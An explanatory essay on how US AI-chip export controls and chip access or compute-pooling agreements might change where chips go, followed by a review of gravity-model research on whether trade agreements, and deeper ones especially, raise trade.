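# Do AI Chip Export Controls and Compute-Sharing Agreements Change Where Chips Go?

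## How AI chips reach data centres, and what controls and agreements try to change

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. A handful of companies design them, one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and buyers around the world install them by the thousand in data centres. Since October 2022, the United States has required a government licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. This rule is an export control, which forbids sending listed goods to certain places, users or uses without permission. Over the same period, governments have signed agreements that promise other countries chips or time on machines that contain them. Both kinds of measure aim to change who gets compute, the computing capacity available for AI, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them.

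### The route of one chip

The American company Nvidia launched the H100, an AI chip, in 2022 at about $34,000 apiece, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it, so it depends on foreign firms. Fortune (2025) lists the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses machines from ASML in the Netherlands and other toolmakers, and component suppliers such as South Korea's SK Hynix. TSMC does most of this manufacturing in Taiwan. The H100 also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory.

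Fabrication produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC then packages the die by setting it beside stacks of memory on a thin slice of silicon. Packaging was the main bottleneck in the supply chain from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. While packaging is scarce, a chip that cannot go to China goes to the next customer in the queue, so controls mostly change who gets the chips and have little effect on how many are made.

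*How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that manufacturers build the finished package into a device called an accelerator, then put accelerators into servers that slot into data-centre racks. Server makers and distributors often buy from Nvidia and resell, so Nvidia does not always sell directly to the company that will run the machine. The data-centre operator may then train models itself or rent the chips over a network to a customer in another country, who can use them remotely without importing them.

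The American government therefore has clear legal power over the first company in the supply chain, but it has no customs post near the factory and usually no contact with the final user.

### How a US control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new class of goods for high-performance chips and required a licence to send them to China.

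Whether a chip belongs to the class depends on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The 2022 threshold was 4,800, and it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia promptly made versions for China with slower links, the A800 and H800.

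BIS closed that route a year later. It dropped the link-speed test, kept the 4,800 TPP limit and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip can now fall under the strictest controls with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more. Export Compliance Daily reported that a lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the lower tier's limits of 2,400 and 3.2. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats this back-and-forth as the pattern of the whole period. That seems fair for the thresholds, because designers can work out from a published limit exactly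 how much performance to remove.

A seller needs a licence to export a chip above the threshold. Approval depends on the review policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which BIS can change without changing the threshold. In 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications for China, and expected about 1,600 more applications a year. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to some 40 more countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. It also began requiring a licence to sell a restricted chip anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that Chinese firms could otherwise set up servers in other countries and train their models there.

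BIS can also restrict sales to named buyers through its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote. The weakness of any such list is that companies can restructure. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which sold its Honor phone business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology.

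The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips that never enter the United States, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to buyers in Asia. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is. BIS used the rule against Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and wrote a version for AI chips in 2022. The rule depends on what the foreign company knows, and the 2022 version applied where there was "knowledge" that the item was going to China.

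### Where officials can see a chip

The foundry is the best place to look, because there is in effect only one. In 2023 BIS told chip factories to suspect that they need a licence if a customer from a listed country orders a chip that will end up with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Under a January 2025 due diligence rule, chip factories and packagers must also presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has approved status or other evidence rebuts the presumption. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS has since narrowed the ways to rebut it.

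Since late 2023, American exporters have had to flag restricted products at the start of the goods description in their electronic export filings and put the control classification on the invoice. This gives US officials information about these goods that ordinary trade statistics lack, but only for exports from the United States. A server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian warehouse generates no such filing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) addresses this gap for one group of chips. Sellers who want case-by-case review for China must have samples from each shipment tested by an independent laboratory in the United States and export the goods from there. Shipments to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

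After the first sale, the government depends largely on sellers, who must ask who the customer is and act on the warning signs that BIS publishes as "red flags". The Congressional Research Service notes that the knowledge standard limits a company's liability for what happens to its exports, and that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. Smugglers, who move controlled goods to forbidden destinations or users, mostly exploit the stage after the first sale.

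A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. At Epoch AI's figure of around 1,000 watts a chip, 10,000 chips draw about ten megawatts before cooling. Outsiders cannot see who uses those chips remotely, and for years BIS did not try to regulate remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's published advice was that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to the customer. The newest rule departs from that advice.

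### The rules in order

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to China and presumes denial.
- October 2023: BIS adds the density test, some 40 more countries, and Chinese-owned buyers anywhere.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- April 2025: BIS tells Nvidia that the H20 now needs a licence for China.
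- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review for China.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access, adds five countries and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

Some of these dates need care in before-and-after comparisons of shipments. The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that it never did. Any effect the rule had on shipments in early 2025 therefore came from buyers expecting it to be enforced.

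In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia directly that exports of its H20 chip needed a licence, without changing any published threshold. The public learned of this when Nvidia (2025) disclosed it to investors. Four months later, BIS approved H20 sales again on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The rules for the H20 changed twice within a single year, so any comparison has to rely on very short periods.

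### Two kinds of agreement

Under an access agreement, one government lets another country's organisations buy controlled chips on conditions, such as limits on who may use them. Such an agreement has a purpose only where exports are controlled. For instance, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the November 2026 rules, under which exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved organisations take part. In pooled computing, several countries pay for machines and share time on them, as the European Union and its member states do with supercomputers through a joint body, EuroHPC.

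Access agreements and pooled computing need different tests. In an access agreement, a government relaxes its own restrictions, so the effect is the difference between the chips that arrive under the deal and those that ordinary licensing would have allowed anyway. If BIS would have approved most of the applications, the agreement may have changed little except the paperwork. The effect of pooled computing depends on whether members buy a machine together that none could have afforded alone, or only contribute what they would have spent at home. The number of chips announced is not enough to establish either effect.

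### What counts as an effect

Here, a control or agreement is effective to the extent that it changes flows of chips or compute from what they would have been without it. This is a narrower question than whether the policy served American security. A control could be effective even if sales to China rose after it, as long as they would have risen much faster without it. Sales could also fall for reasons unrelated to US policy. After BIS approved the H20 in August 2025, the Chinese government raised security concerns about it and in effect blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Chinese government's actions therefore partly explain the low sales in those months.

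A fall in direct sales is also a different thing from a fall in the compute that the target country can use. Buyers who lose their supplier look for others. They can switch legally to a supplier in another country. (Economists call this trade diversion, while export-control officials say "diversion" when they mean smuggling, so "supplier substitution" is the safer term for the legal switch.) They can smuggle, they can rent, and their own industry can make more. The accounts have to balance:

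Net loss of compute = direct sales lost − (legal purchases from other suppliers + smuggling + remote access + extra domestic production)

Each term measures the change from what would have happened without the rule, over the same period and in the same unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power as a given set of chips. Domestic production counts only if the rule caused it, since Chinese factories would have expanded to some degree anyway. Each chip counts only once, so chips smuggled into a third country and rented to a Chinese firm there count as either smuggling or remote access.

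The numbers below are invented, to show the arithmetic for one year.

| Source of compute (thousand H100e) | Without the rule | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | 1,000 | 300 | −700 |
| Other foreign suppliers | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Smuggling | 0 | 150 | +150 |
| Remote access | 0 | 200 | +200 |
| Domestic production | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,000 | −200 |

Direct sales fall by 70%, and total compute by about 17%. The control would look very effective to someone who saw only the seller's accounts, and very leaky to someone who saw only smuggling and rentals. Suppose direct sales in the year before the rule were 400,000. A before-and-after comparison would then show a drop of 100,000, although the rule reduced sales by 700,000 compared with what they would have been without it. Nobody can observe the figures in the "without the rule" column, so any study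 of the controls has to estimate them.

The net figure is also sensitive to errors because it is a small difference between large quantities. Smuggling is hidden, so the estimate of 150,000 could easily be too low by 100,000. If the true amount were 250,000, the net loss would halve to 100,000. If the other channels together came to more than 700,000, the target would end up with more compute than without the rule.

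By TPP, an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100. But Nvidia optimised the H20 for memory bandwidth and for inference, the work of running a finished model, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Counting a year of H20 sales in H100e therefore understates their value to a company that mainly wants to serve users, and also understates the loss from banning the chip.

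## Whether trade agreements raise trade: the gravity studies

A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments promise to lower tariffs and other barriers to each other's goods. The number of these treaties and the volume of world trade have grown together for decades. *Estimating the effects of trade agreements* (Larch and Yotov, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two for 89 countries since 1980. This doesn't show that the agreements raised trade, because trade also grew as incomes rose and shipping became cheaper. To measure an agreement's effect, economists have to estimate what its members would have traded without it, just as studies of the chip controls have to estimate sales without the rule. Jan Tinbergen made the first attempt in 1962. Most economists since have used his gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the costs of trading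 between them.

### The equation

The name comes from physics. Two countries trade more the larger their economies are, and less the further apart they lie. Tinbergen's version, with logarithms (ln) throughout, is:

ln Xᵢⱼₜ = b₁·RTAᵢⱼₜ + b₂·ln DISTᵢⱼ + b₃·ln GDPᵢₜ + b₄·ln GDPⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here Xᵢⱼₜ is the value of exports from country i to country j in year t, DISTᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the two GDP terms are the yearly output of the exporter and the importer. RTA stands for regional trade agreement, a deal between particular countries rather than a worldwide one. The RTA variable equals 1 in years when the pair has such an agreement in force and 0 otherwise. The error term ε captures everything else that affects trade. The b's are coefficients, estimated so that the equation fits the recorded trade as closely as possible.

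Larch and Yotov fitted this equation to manufacturing trade among their 89 countries from 1980 to 2016, and this crude model accounted for 57% of the variation. The coefficient on distance was −1.257, so a pair 1% further apart traded about 1.26% less. The coefficient on the agreement was 0.334. Because trade enters the equation as a logarithm, the percentage effect is exp(b) − 1, so pairs with an agreement traded 39.7% more than similar pairs without one, not 33.4% more. The conversion makes little difference for small coefficients (0.05 becomes 5.1%), but 0.69 corresponds to a doubling of trade and −1 to a fall of 63%.

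### What the modern versions add

Tinbergen's equation leaves out how far two countries are from their other trading partners. Australia and New Zealand trade a lot with each other partly because both are so far from everyone else. Two countries the same distance apart in the middle of Europe, with a dozen other suppliers nearby, would trade less. James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop showed in 2003 how to include this remoteness in the model, and called it multilateral resistance. Richard Baldwin and Daria Taglioni later called leaving it out "the gold medal mistake" of gravity work.

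Baier, Yotov and Zylkin (2019), in *On the Widely Differing Effects of Free Trade Agreements*, use a form of the equation that includes it:

Xᵢⱼ = Eⱼ × (Aᵢwᵢ⁻ᶿτᵢⱼ⁻ᶿ) / Σₗ(Aₗwₗ⁻ᶿτₗⱼ⁻ᶿ)

Eⱼ is total spending by buyers in country j on domestic and imported goods. Aᵢ is the quality of the exporter's technology, wᵢ is its wages, and τᵢⱼ is the cost of getting goods from i to j. The exponent θ measures how strongly buyers respond to cost. The sum in the denominator covers every supplier l, including j's own producers, so an exporter's market share depends on how its offer compares with all the others. If a government bans one supplier from selling to j, that supplier's term drops out of the sum and the others' shares rise, which is how the equation represents supplier substitution.

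Economists cannot measure technology or remoteness well, so they put fixed effects in their place. A fixed effect is a separate constant that the computer estimates for each member of a group. The standard equation now has three sets of them:

Xᵢⱼₜ = exp(b·RTAᵢⱼₜ + πᵢₜ + χⱼₜ + γᵢⱼ) + εᵢⱼₜ

The exporter-year effect πᵢₜ absorbs whatever moved all of a country's exports alike in a given year, for example German wages or a good year for German factories in 2005. The importer-year effect χⱼₜ does the same for each buyer country's imports. The pair effect γᵢⱼ absorbs distance, shared language, colonial history and everything else about the two countries that stays constant. The coefficient b therefore measures only whether trade between two countries rose once their agreement was in force, relative to their trade with everybody else. This is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the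 change in affected pairs with the change in unaffected pairs over the same period.

Gravity studies also now fit the equation to the value of trade rather than its logarithm. João Santos Silva and Silvana Tenreyro argued for this change in 2006, using Poisson regression, an estimator first developed for counts. Zero has no logarithm, so the older method dropped every pair of countries that traded nothing. It could also give biased coefficients if trade was more erratic for some pairs than for others. Larch and Yotov found that zeros made up only about 2% of their data and that leaving them out changed nothing. Their agreement coefficient still fell from 0.182 to 0.138 when they switched to Poisson, which they attribute to the greater weight Poisson gives to large flows.

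Zeros in the trade data would matter far more for chips than in studies of trade agreements, because a fully effective ban reduces recorded sales to zero and a regression in logarithms would drop those observations.

### The dispute over the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the common rules of world trade. It took over in 1995 from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1948. Economists generally assumed that membership raised trade until Andrew Rose tested the assumption in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (2003; shorter version in the *American Economic Review*, 2004). Rose used 234,597 observations of trade between pairs of countries and territories from 1948 to 1999. The equation included distance, output, income per head and many other traits, such as common language, land borders and shared currency. Rose added variables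 for whether both partners, or only one, belonged to the GATT or WTO, and another for pairs in which a rich country charged lower tariffs on a poor country's goods under the Generalized System of Preferences.

The coefficient for two members was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for the tariff preferences was 0.86, or 136% more trade, so the data and method could produce a large effect. Rose then varied the sample, the period and the estimator, and reported 80 estimates of the effect of joint membership. Their average was 0.05. Thirty-nine were negative, and only four were above 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of trade.

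When Rose dropped distance and output from the equation, members appeared to trade about three and a half times as much as non-members. A simple comparison of the trade figures would show roughly the same gap, and the ordinary gravity variables account for nearly all of it.

Rose suggested two reasons for the missing effect. The GATT had rarely forced developing countries to lower their barriers, and members often gave outsiders the same low tariffs that they gave each other. Comparing members with outsiders misses any benefit that both receive. Chip controls can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. When chips barred from China go to other customers, an analyst who compares China's purchases with everyone else's would count each diverted chip twice, as a loss for China and a gain for the others, and would overstate the effect.

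Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei, economists at the International Monetary Fund, replied to Rose in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly*, published in a journal in 2007. They measured imports, whereas Rose had averaged trade in both directions. They also controlled for each country's remoteness and let the effect of membership differ between kinds of members and kinds of goods. They concluded that the WTO had added about 120% to world trade. Industrial countries, which had bargained over tariffs with each other, saw large gains, but most developing members, which had conceded little, did not. Trade also did not grow in the sectors that governments had kept out of the negotiations.

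The Economist (2005) judged the disagreement "more apparent than real", since Subramanian and Wei accepted that the WTO demands too little of its poorer members and had historically neglected agriculture, textiles and clothing. That seems right, though incomplete. Rose estimated about 60% more trade for industrial countries alone, but with weak statistical support. Neither side found much gain from membership without commitments.

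Michael Tomz, Judith Goldstein and Douglas Rivers objected instead that Rose had counted many colonies and newly independent states as outsiders, although they had rights and duties under the GATT without formally joining. Rose had acknowledged that formal accession might come before or after accession in practice. Studies that date a chip agreement by its signing ceremony could make the same kind of error, because the agreement may take effect earlier or later.

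Larch and Yotov later showed how much of the dispute comes from differences in method by adding the improvements to the gravity model one at a time and running each version on the same data. The table shows their coefficients converted into percentages.

| Version of the model | Effect of a regional agreement on trade | Effect of GATT/WTO membership |
|---|---|---|
| Size and distance only | +40% | not included |
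| Adds language, borders, colonial ties and WTO membership | +14% | +122% |
| Exporter-year and importer-year effects | +13% | +36% |
| Adds pair effects | +20% | −1% |
| Switches to Poisson | +15% | −2% |
| Adds domestic sales | +75% | +66% |
| Adds a common globalisation trend | +27% | +25% |
| Uses every year of data | +24% | +30% |

With pair effects the WTO effect disappears, as Rose had found. It returns once the data include domestic sales, the goods that each country's producers sell at home. A country that joins the WTO tends to lower its barriers to all foreign suppliers at once. The importer-year effect absorbs any change that applies equally to all foreign suppliers, so the change is visible only in comparison with the country's purchases of its own goods. But almost every country has shifted from domestic to foreign goods since 1980, with or without agreements, so Larch and Yotov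 subtract that common trend, which cuts the WTO effect from 66% to 25%.

The estimates in the agreement column range from 13% to 75% on one dataset, although studies usually report a single number. Part of the early drop, from 40% to 14%, comes from accounting for WTO membership, which the first version left out. Countries with regional agreements also tended to belong to the WTO, so the 40% estimate included the effect of both. The same problem arises when a government signs a chip access agreement while loosening its licensing rules.

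### Why countries sign with the partners they do

Governments choose their treaty partners with trade in mind, so comparing pairs of countries with and without agreements is not enough to measure how much the agreements raise trade. Baier and Bergstrand (2002), in *On the Economic Determinants of Free Trade Agreements*, found that two countries are more likely to have an agreement if they are close together, far from the rest of the world, and large and similar in economic size. Countries like that trade heavily anyway, so some of the difference in trade between pairs that sign and pairs that do not is due to selection.

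Selection can bias an estimate in either direction. Governments may sign with countries they already trade with, or with those they expect to trade with soon, perhaps because firms on both sides are already planning factories. A simple comparison then attributes to the agreement trade that would have happened anyway. Kohl (2014), in *Do we really know that trade agreements increase trade?*, asks whether causation might run from trade to treaties. But governments may also sign where domestic regulations have held trade below what the countries' size and distance would suggest, because a treaty could raise trade more there. A simple comparison then understates the agreement's effect.

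The usual remedy for selection is an instrumental variable, something that affects whether countries sign an agreement but doesn't otherwise affect their trade. Good instruments are hard to find. Rose tried measures of democracy and civil rights as instruments for GATT membership and got implausible, often negative results because the measures were barely related to which countries joined.

Baier and Bergstrand (2007), in *Do free trade agreements actually increase members' international trade?*, followed pairs of countries from 1960 to 2000 at five-year intervals. They gave each pair its own fixed effect, so the estimate came from changes within a pair over time. In the 2005 working-paper version, they also tested instrumental variables and concluded that these adjust poorly for selection and that following pairs over time works better.

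Their estimate of the effect rose about fivefold. On average, an agreement roughly doubled trade between two members after ten years. Selection had therefore lowered the earlier estimate, which fits the explanation about regulations better than the one about existing trade. Larch and Yotov's estimate also rose when they added pair effects, but only from 13% to 20%, and none of their preferred estimates is close to a doubling. Roy (2008), in *Do Customs Union Members Engage In More Bilateral Trade Than Free Trade Agreement Members?*, traced the doubling to customs unions, whose members also charge a common tariff on goods from outside. Roy found that free trade agreements, whose members each keep their own external tariffs, did not double trade.

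Pair effects remove only what stays constant about a pair of countries. If two governments sign an agreement because they expect a trade boom, the boom will look like an effect of the agreement. One check is whether trade starts to rise before the agreement. Baier and colleagues tested for this up to six years before and found no sizeable rise, which is reassuring about the average trade agreement.

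Pair effects are less reassuring for chip agreements because they remove only lasting differences between pairs of countries. A government is most likely to seek an access agreement when its companies have already found the money and electricity for a large data centre. Pair effects cannot remove that recent surge in demand, so the agreement and the chips would arrive together whether or not one caused the other.

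### How unequal the effects are

Tinbergen's 1962 results already pointed to a difficulty with averages. When he entered the British Commonwealth and the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) as separate arrangements, he found almost no effect on trade. When he used one variable for membership in any preferential arrangement, he estimated that membership more than doubled trade.

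Half a century later, Kohl again estimated the effect of each agreement separately. Kohl compared changes in trade over time, which removes the fixed traits of each pair of countries, and allowed for agreements that take years to phase in. The average gain in trade was at most 50%, whereas some earlier studies had put it as high as 420%. More than half of the agreements had no discernible effect, and only about a quarter raised trade.

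Baier and colleagues found a larger share of successful agreements than Kohl did, using data on manufacturing in 70 countries from 1986 to 2006. On average, an agreement raised trade by 34% (a coefficient of 0.293). With a typical value of 4 for θ, that is equivalent to a cut of about 7% in the cost of trade between members. Of their 65 agreements, 35 had a positive and statistically significant effect, 25 had no significant effect, and 5 had a significantly negative one. They attribute the difference from Kohl mainly to their inclusion of domestic sales. When they dropped those sales, or went back to regression in logarithms, the share of successful agreements fell substantially, but the ranking of agreements from strongest to weakest hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the share.

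Both counts may include agreements that raised trade. An estimate for a single agreement rests on far fewer observations than an average over 65 agreements, so a real but modest gain can easily be statistically insignificant.

The estimated effects of trade agreements vary widely, even within Europe. A column on the economics site VoxEU reports estimates by Baier, Bergstrand, Peter Egger and Patrick McLaughlin that the European Union (EU) raised trade between its members by 127% to 146% after ten to fifteen years. They estimate that the European Free Trade Association, a looser bloc, raised trade between its members by 35%. The agreements differ greatly in how much they commit their members to, but whether that explains the gap is a separate question.

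Baier and colleagues estimated the effect of trade agreements separately for each pair of countries in each direction, producing 908 estimates. Only about a third of the variation in these estimates was between agreements. The other two-thirds was within agreements, and almost half of that was between the two directions of trade within the same pair. When Poland joined the EU, its exports to existing members grew by more than their exports to Poland. For Austria and Sweden, imports from existing members grew by more than exports to them.

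Some of this spread is noise. Small economies such as Malta and Cyprus have some of the largest and some of the smallest effects, as expected if a few big orders can swing the figures, and Baier and colleagues acknowledge that other events at the time of signing may have affected individual estimates. They therefore looked for patterns across all 908 estimates. Effects were weaker for pairs that were further apart or already had an agreement, and stronger for larger economies.

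Baier and colleagues also measured how long the gains took. The coefficient was 0.093 when an agreement began, too small to distinguish from zero, with a further 0.199 five years later. Trade growth peaked between three and six years after signing. The access agreements for chips are very young by that standard, though a chip order takes less time than tariff cuts that governments phase in over a decade.

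### Agreements that begin in different years

Gravity researchers have recently found that the standard method can give wrong estimates when agreements start at different dates and their effects are slow and unequal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement makes trade between its members grow by an extra 5% a year. One pair signs in 2000 and another in 2005. Between 2005 and 2007 the later pair gains about 10% from its agreement, but the earlier pair is still gaining 5% a year from its own. If a regression uses the earlier pair as part of the comparison group, that comparison puts the effect of the second agreement at zero, because both pairs are growing at the same rate.

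Econometricians call these "forbidden comparisons". The ordinary regression mixes them with sound ones, and some effects can enter the average with a negative weight. Nagengast and Yotov (2023), in *Staggered Difference-in-Differences in Gravity Settings*, fixed this inside the gravity model. They replaced the single agreement variable with a separate one for each group of pairs whose agreements started in the same year, in each year after the start. The only pairs left for comparison are those with no agreement or none yet. The rest of the model, including the three sets of fixed effects, the Poisson estimator and the domestic sales, is unchanged. The estimated gain in trade rose from 18.1% to about 46% and was spread over more years.

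That is a large revision of a figure that had seemed settled, and it came only two or three years ago. The revision rests on the assumptions that trade in treated and untreated pairs would have followed parallel paths without the agreement, and that members did not change their trade in anticipation of it. Chip buyers break the second assumption whenever a rule gives them notice, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

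Using the same approach, Nagengast, Rios-Avila and Yotov (2025), in *The European single market and intra-EU trade*, found that the single market had a strong, long-lasting average effect on trade, which varied with the year countries joined. Old and new members both gained, but exports from old members to new ones rose disproportionately. That export pattern matches the earlier estimates for Austria and Sweden but conflicts with the one for Poland.

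## Whether the depth of an agreement matters more than the number of agreements

The EU raised trade between its members much more than the European Free Trade Association did, probably in part because EU members promised each other far more. Economists call the extent of such promises the depth of an agreement, and they have coded the texts of hundreds of treaties to find out whether deeper ones raise trade more. Chip access agreements also differ in what they commit governments to, and a list of signings doesn't show those differences.

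### Number, depth and enforceability

The number of agreements is easier to establish than their depth. On VoxEU, Aaditya Mattoo, Alen Mulabdic and Michele Ruta counted 20 trade agreements in 1990 and 279 at the end of 2015, leaving out any that had lapsed by then. But a country's total can fall even as its commitments become much deeper. *Do Trade Agreements Stimulate International Trade Differently?* (Kohl, Brakman and Garretsen, 2013) lists separate agreements that Poland had with the EU, the European Free Trade Association, Lithuania and Israel, all of which ended when Poland joined the EU in 2004.

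The depth of agreements takes more work to measure than their number. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined depth in 1996 as how far an agreement makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers count what the text covers. In *The design of international trade agreements* (2014), Dür, Baccini and Elsig found 733 agreements from 1945 to 2009, and two people independently coded the texts of 587.

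The depth index runs from 0 to 7. An agreement gets one point if it aims to abolish nearly all tariffs between its members, and one for each of six subjects on which it has a substantive provision: services, investment, product standards, government purchasing, competition and intellectual property. For example, a clause that obliges a country to treat foreign service companies like its own counts as substantive, but a statement that the parties would like to open their service markets does not. The 1985 agreement between the United States and Israel scores 4, while Venezuela's 2008 agreements with Paraguay and Uruguay each score 0. All thirteen agreements that score 7 date from 2000 or later.

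The index arbitrarily gives every subject the same weight. Dür and colleagues therefore built a second measure from 48 more detailed items, using a statistical model that treats them all as signs of one underlying trait. The correlation between the two measures is 0.90, so the weighting makes little difference. The second measure leaves out enforcement and flexibility provisions. Flexibility provisions let a government suspend its commitments, for instance when imports surge. *The politics of trade agreement design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) found that deep agreements tend to be more flexible, so a high depth score may overstate how tightly an agreement binds its members.

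A commitment is enforceable if others can detect a breach and the breach has consequences. Coders who have only the treaty text can check only whether its words create a legal obligation. The World Bank's coding follows a scheme by Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and André Sapir, who sorted the contents of EU and US agreements into 52 policy areas. For each area, they recorded whether the agreement covers it and whether the provision is legally enforceable. To count as enforceable, a provision must state a clearly defined obligation and must not be excluded from dispute settlement, the procedure by which one member can bring a complaint against another.

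Kohl and colleagues applied a simplified version of this scheme, with 17 policy areas, to 296 agreements. The table shows their counts for five of the areas.

| Policy area | Agreements that cover it | Agreements with an enforceable provision | Enforceable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import restrictions | 292 | 292 | 100% |
| Competition | 209 | 181 | 87% |
| Government purchasing | 172 | 103 | 60% |
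| Investment | 162 | 85 | 52% |
| Services | 168 | 86 | 51% |

Tariff promises are almost always binding, but promises about domestic policy, including AI regulation, often aren't. Almost half of the AI-related provisions in preferential trade agreements (PTAs) use unenforceable language, according to *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a paper from the European Centre for International Political Economy.

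### What the estimates say about depth

Even a crude ranking of trade agreements by type suggests that their content matters. Christopher Magee found in 2008 that customs unions raised trade by about 129% in the long run and free trade agreements by about 66%. Partial agreements, which cover only some goods, had no statistically significant effect.

Dür and colleagues used their depth index instead of agreement types. Their gravity model covered 536 agreements and 179 countries, with a fixed effect for each pair of countries. When they treated all agreements alike, they found that an agreement raised trade by 31%. They then added the depth index, along with exporter-year and importer-year effects, and each extra point of depth was associated with about 13% more trade. They also split the agreements at the median depth and followed each half over time. Their estimates of how much more members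 traded than they would have without an agreement are as follows.

| Period | Deep agreements | Shallow agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before signing | +24% | +4% |
| First five years after signing | +27% | −1% |
| 5 to 15 years after | +47% | +11% |
| More than 15 years after | +45% | +13% |

One objection is that deep agreements also cut tariffs more, so the tariff cuts could explain the apparent effect of depth on trade. Dür and colleagues had no direct measure of tariff cuts, so they used the number of years over which an agreement phases them in, reasoning that governments spread large cuts over a longer time. Controlling for this hardly changed the depth coefficient. But the phase-in period had no detectable relationship with trade, which makes it doubtful that it captures tariff cuts well.

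*Trade creation and trade diversion in deep agreements*, by Mattoo, Mulabdic and Ruta, controlled for tariffs directly and used the World Bank's coding to count the legally enforceable provisions in the agreements of 96 countries between 2002 and 2014. It found that a deep agreement raised trade between its members by 44%, and that the increase took about two years to appear. It estimated that the shallow agreement between Peru and Chile raised trade by 10%, the moderately deep one between South Korea and the United States by 14%, and the EU, the deepest in the sample, by 44%. These figures are predictions from one estimated relationship between depth and trade, so the paper didn't test whether trade between Peru and Chile actually rose by 10% because of their agreement.

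Mattoo and colleagues estimate that countries outside the EU also gained, and would export about 30% less to it if the agreement did not exist. They attribute this to rules on subsidies, competition and standards, which help any foreign seller once a government adopts them. Access agreements for chips are unlikely to help outsiders in this way while packaging is scarce, because a shipment to one buyer leaves fewer chips for the others.

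Two simulations compare depth with number more directly. In *A General Equilibrium Assessment of the Economic Impact of Deep Trade Agreements*, Fontagne, Rocha and colleagues (2021) modelled Latin America and the Caribbean, and East Asia and the Pacific. Deepening existing agreements raised trade and welfare more than signing new ones did. In a later version, Fontagne, Rocha and colleagues (2023) put the gain from deepening existing agreements at 5% of world trade and 1% of world output. Both simulations take the estimated link between depth and trade as given, so they add no evidence for it. If the link partly reflects which countries sign deep agreements, the simulated gains are too large.

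### Close partners and bundled provisions

Dür and colleagues' most awkward result is that pairs of countries that later signed deep agreements were already trading 24% more than expected in the five years before signing. In a version of the model without the exporter-year and importer-year effects, the figure was 31%, and pairs that later signed shallow agreements were trading 10% less than expected. They suggest that governments sometimes sign shallow agreements for reasons that have little to do with trade.

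Dür and colleagues attribute the early rise in trade before deep agreements to companies building up business once they know a deal is coming. That is plausible, since large negotiations take years and are rarely secret. They also looked at 6 to 15 years before signing and found no significant difference. But the same pattern would appear if governments opened negotiations because trade had begun to grow. A more cautious comparison uses the five years before signing as the baseline. Trade under deep agreements was then about 19% higher in years 5 to 15 (1.47 divided by 1.24), and trade under shallow ones about 7% higher. Deep agreements still show the larger increase, but the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to 12.

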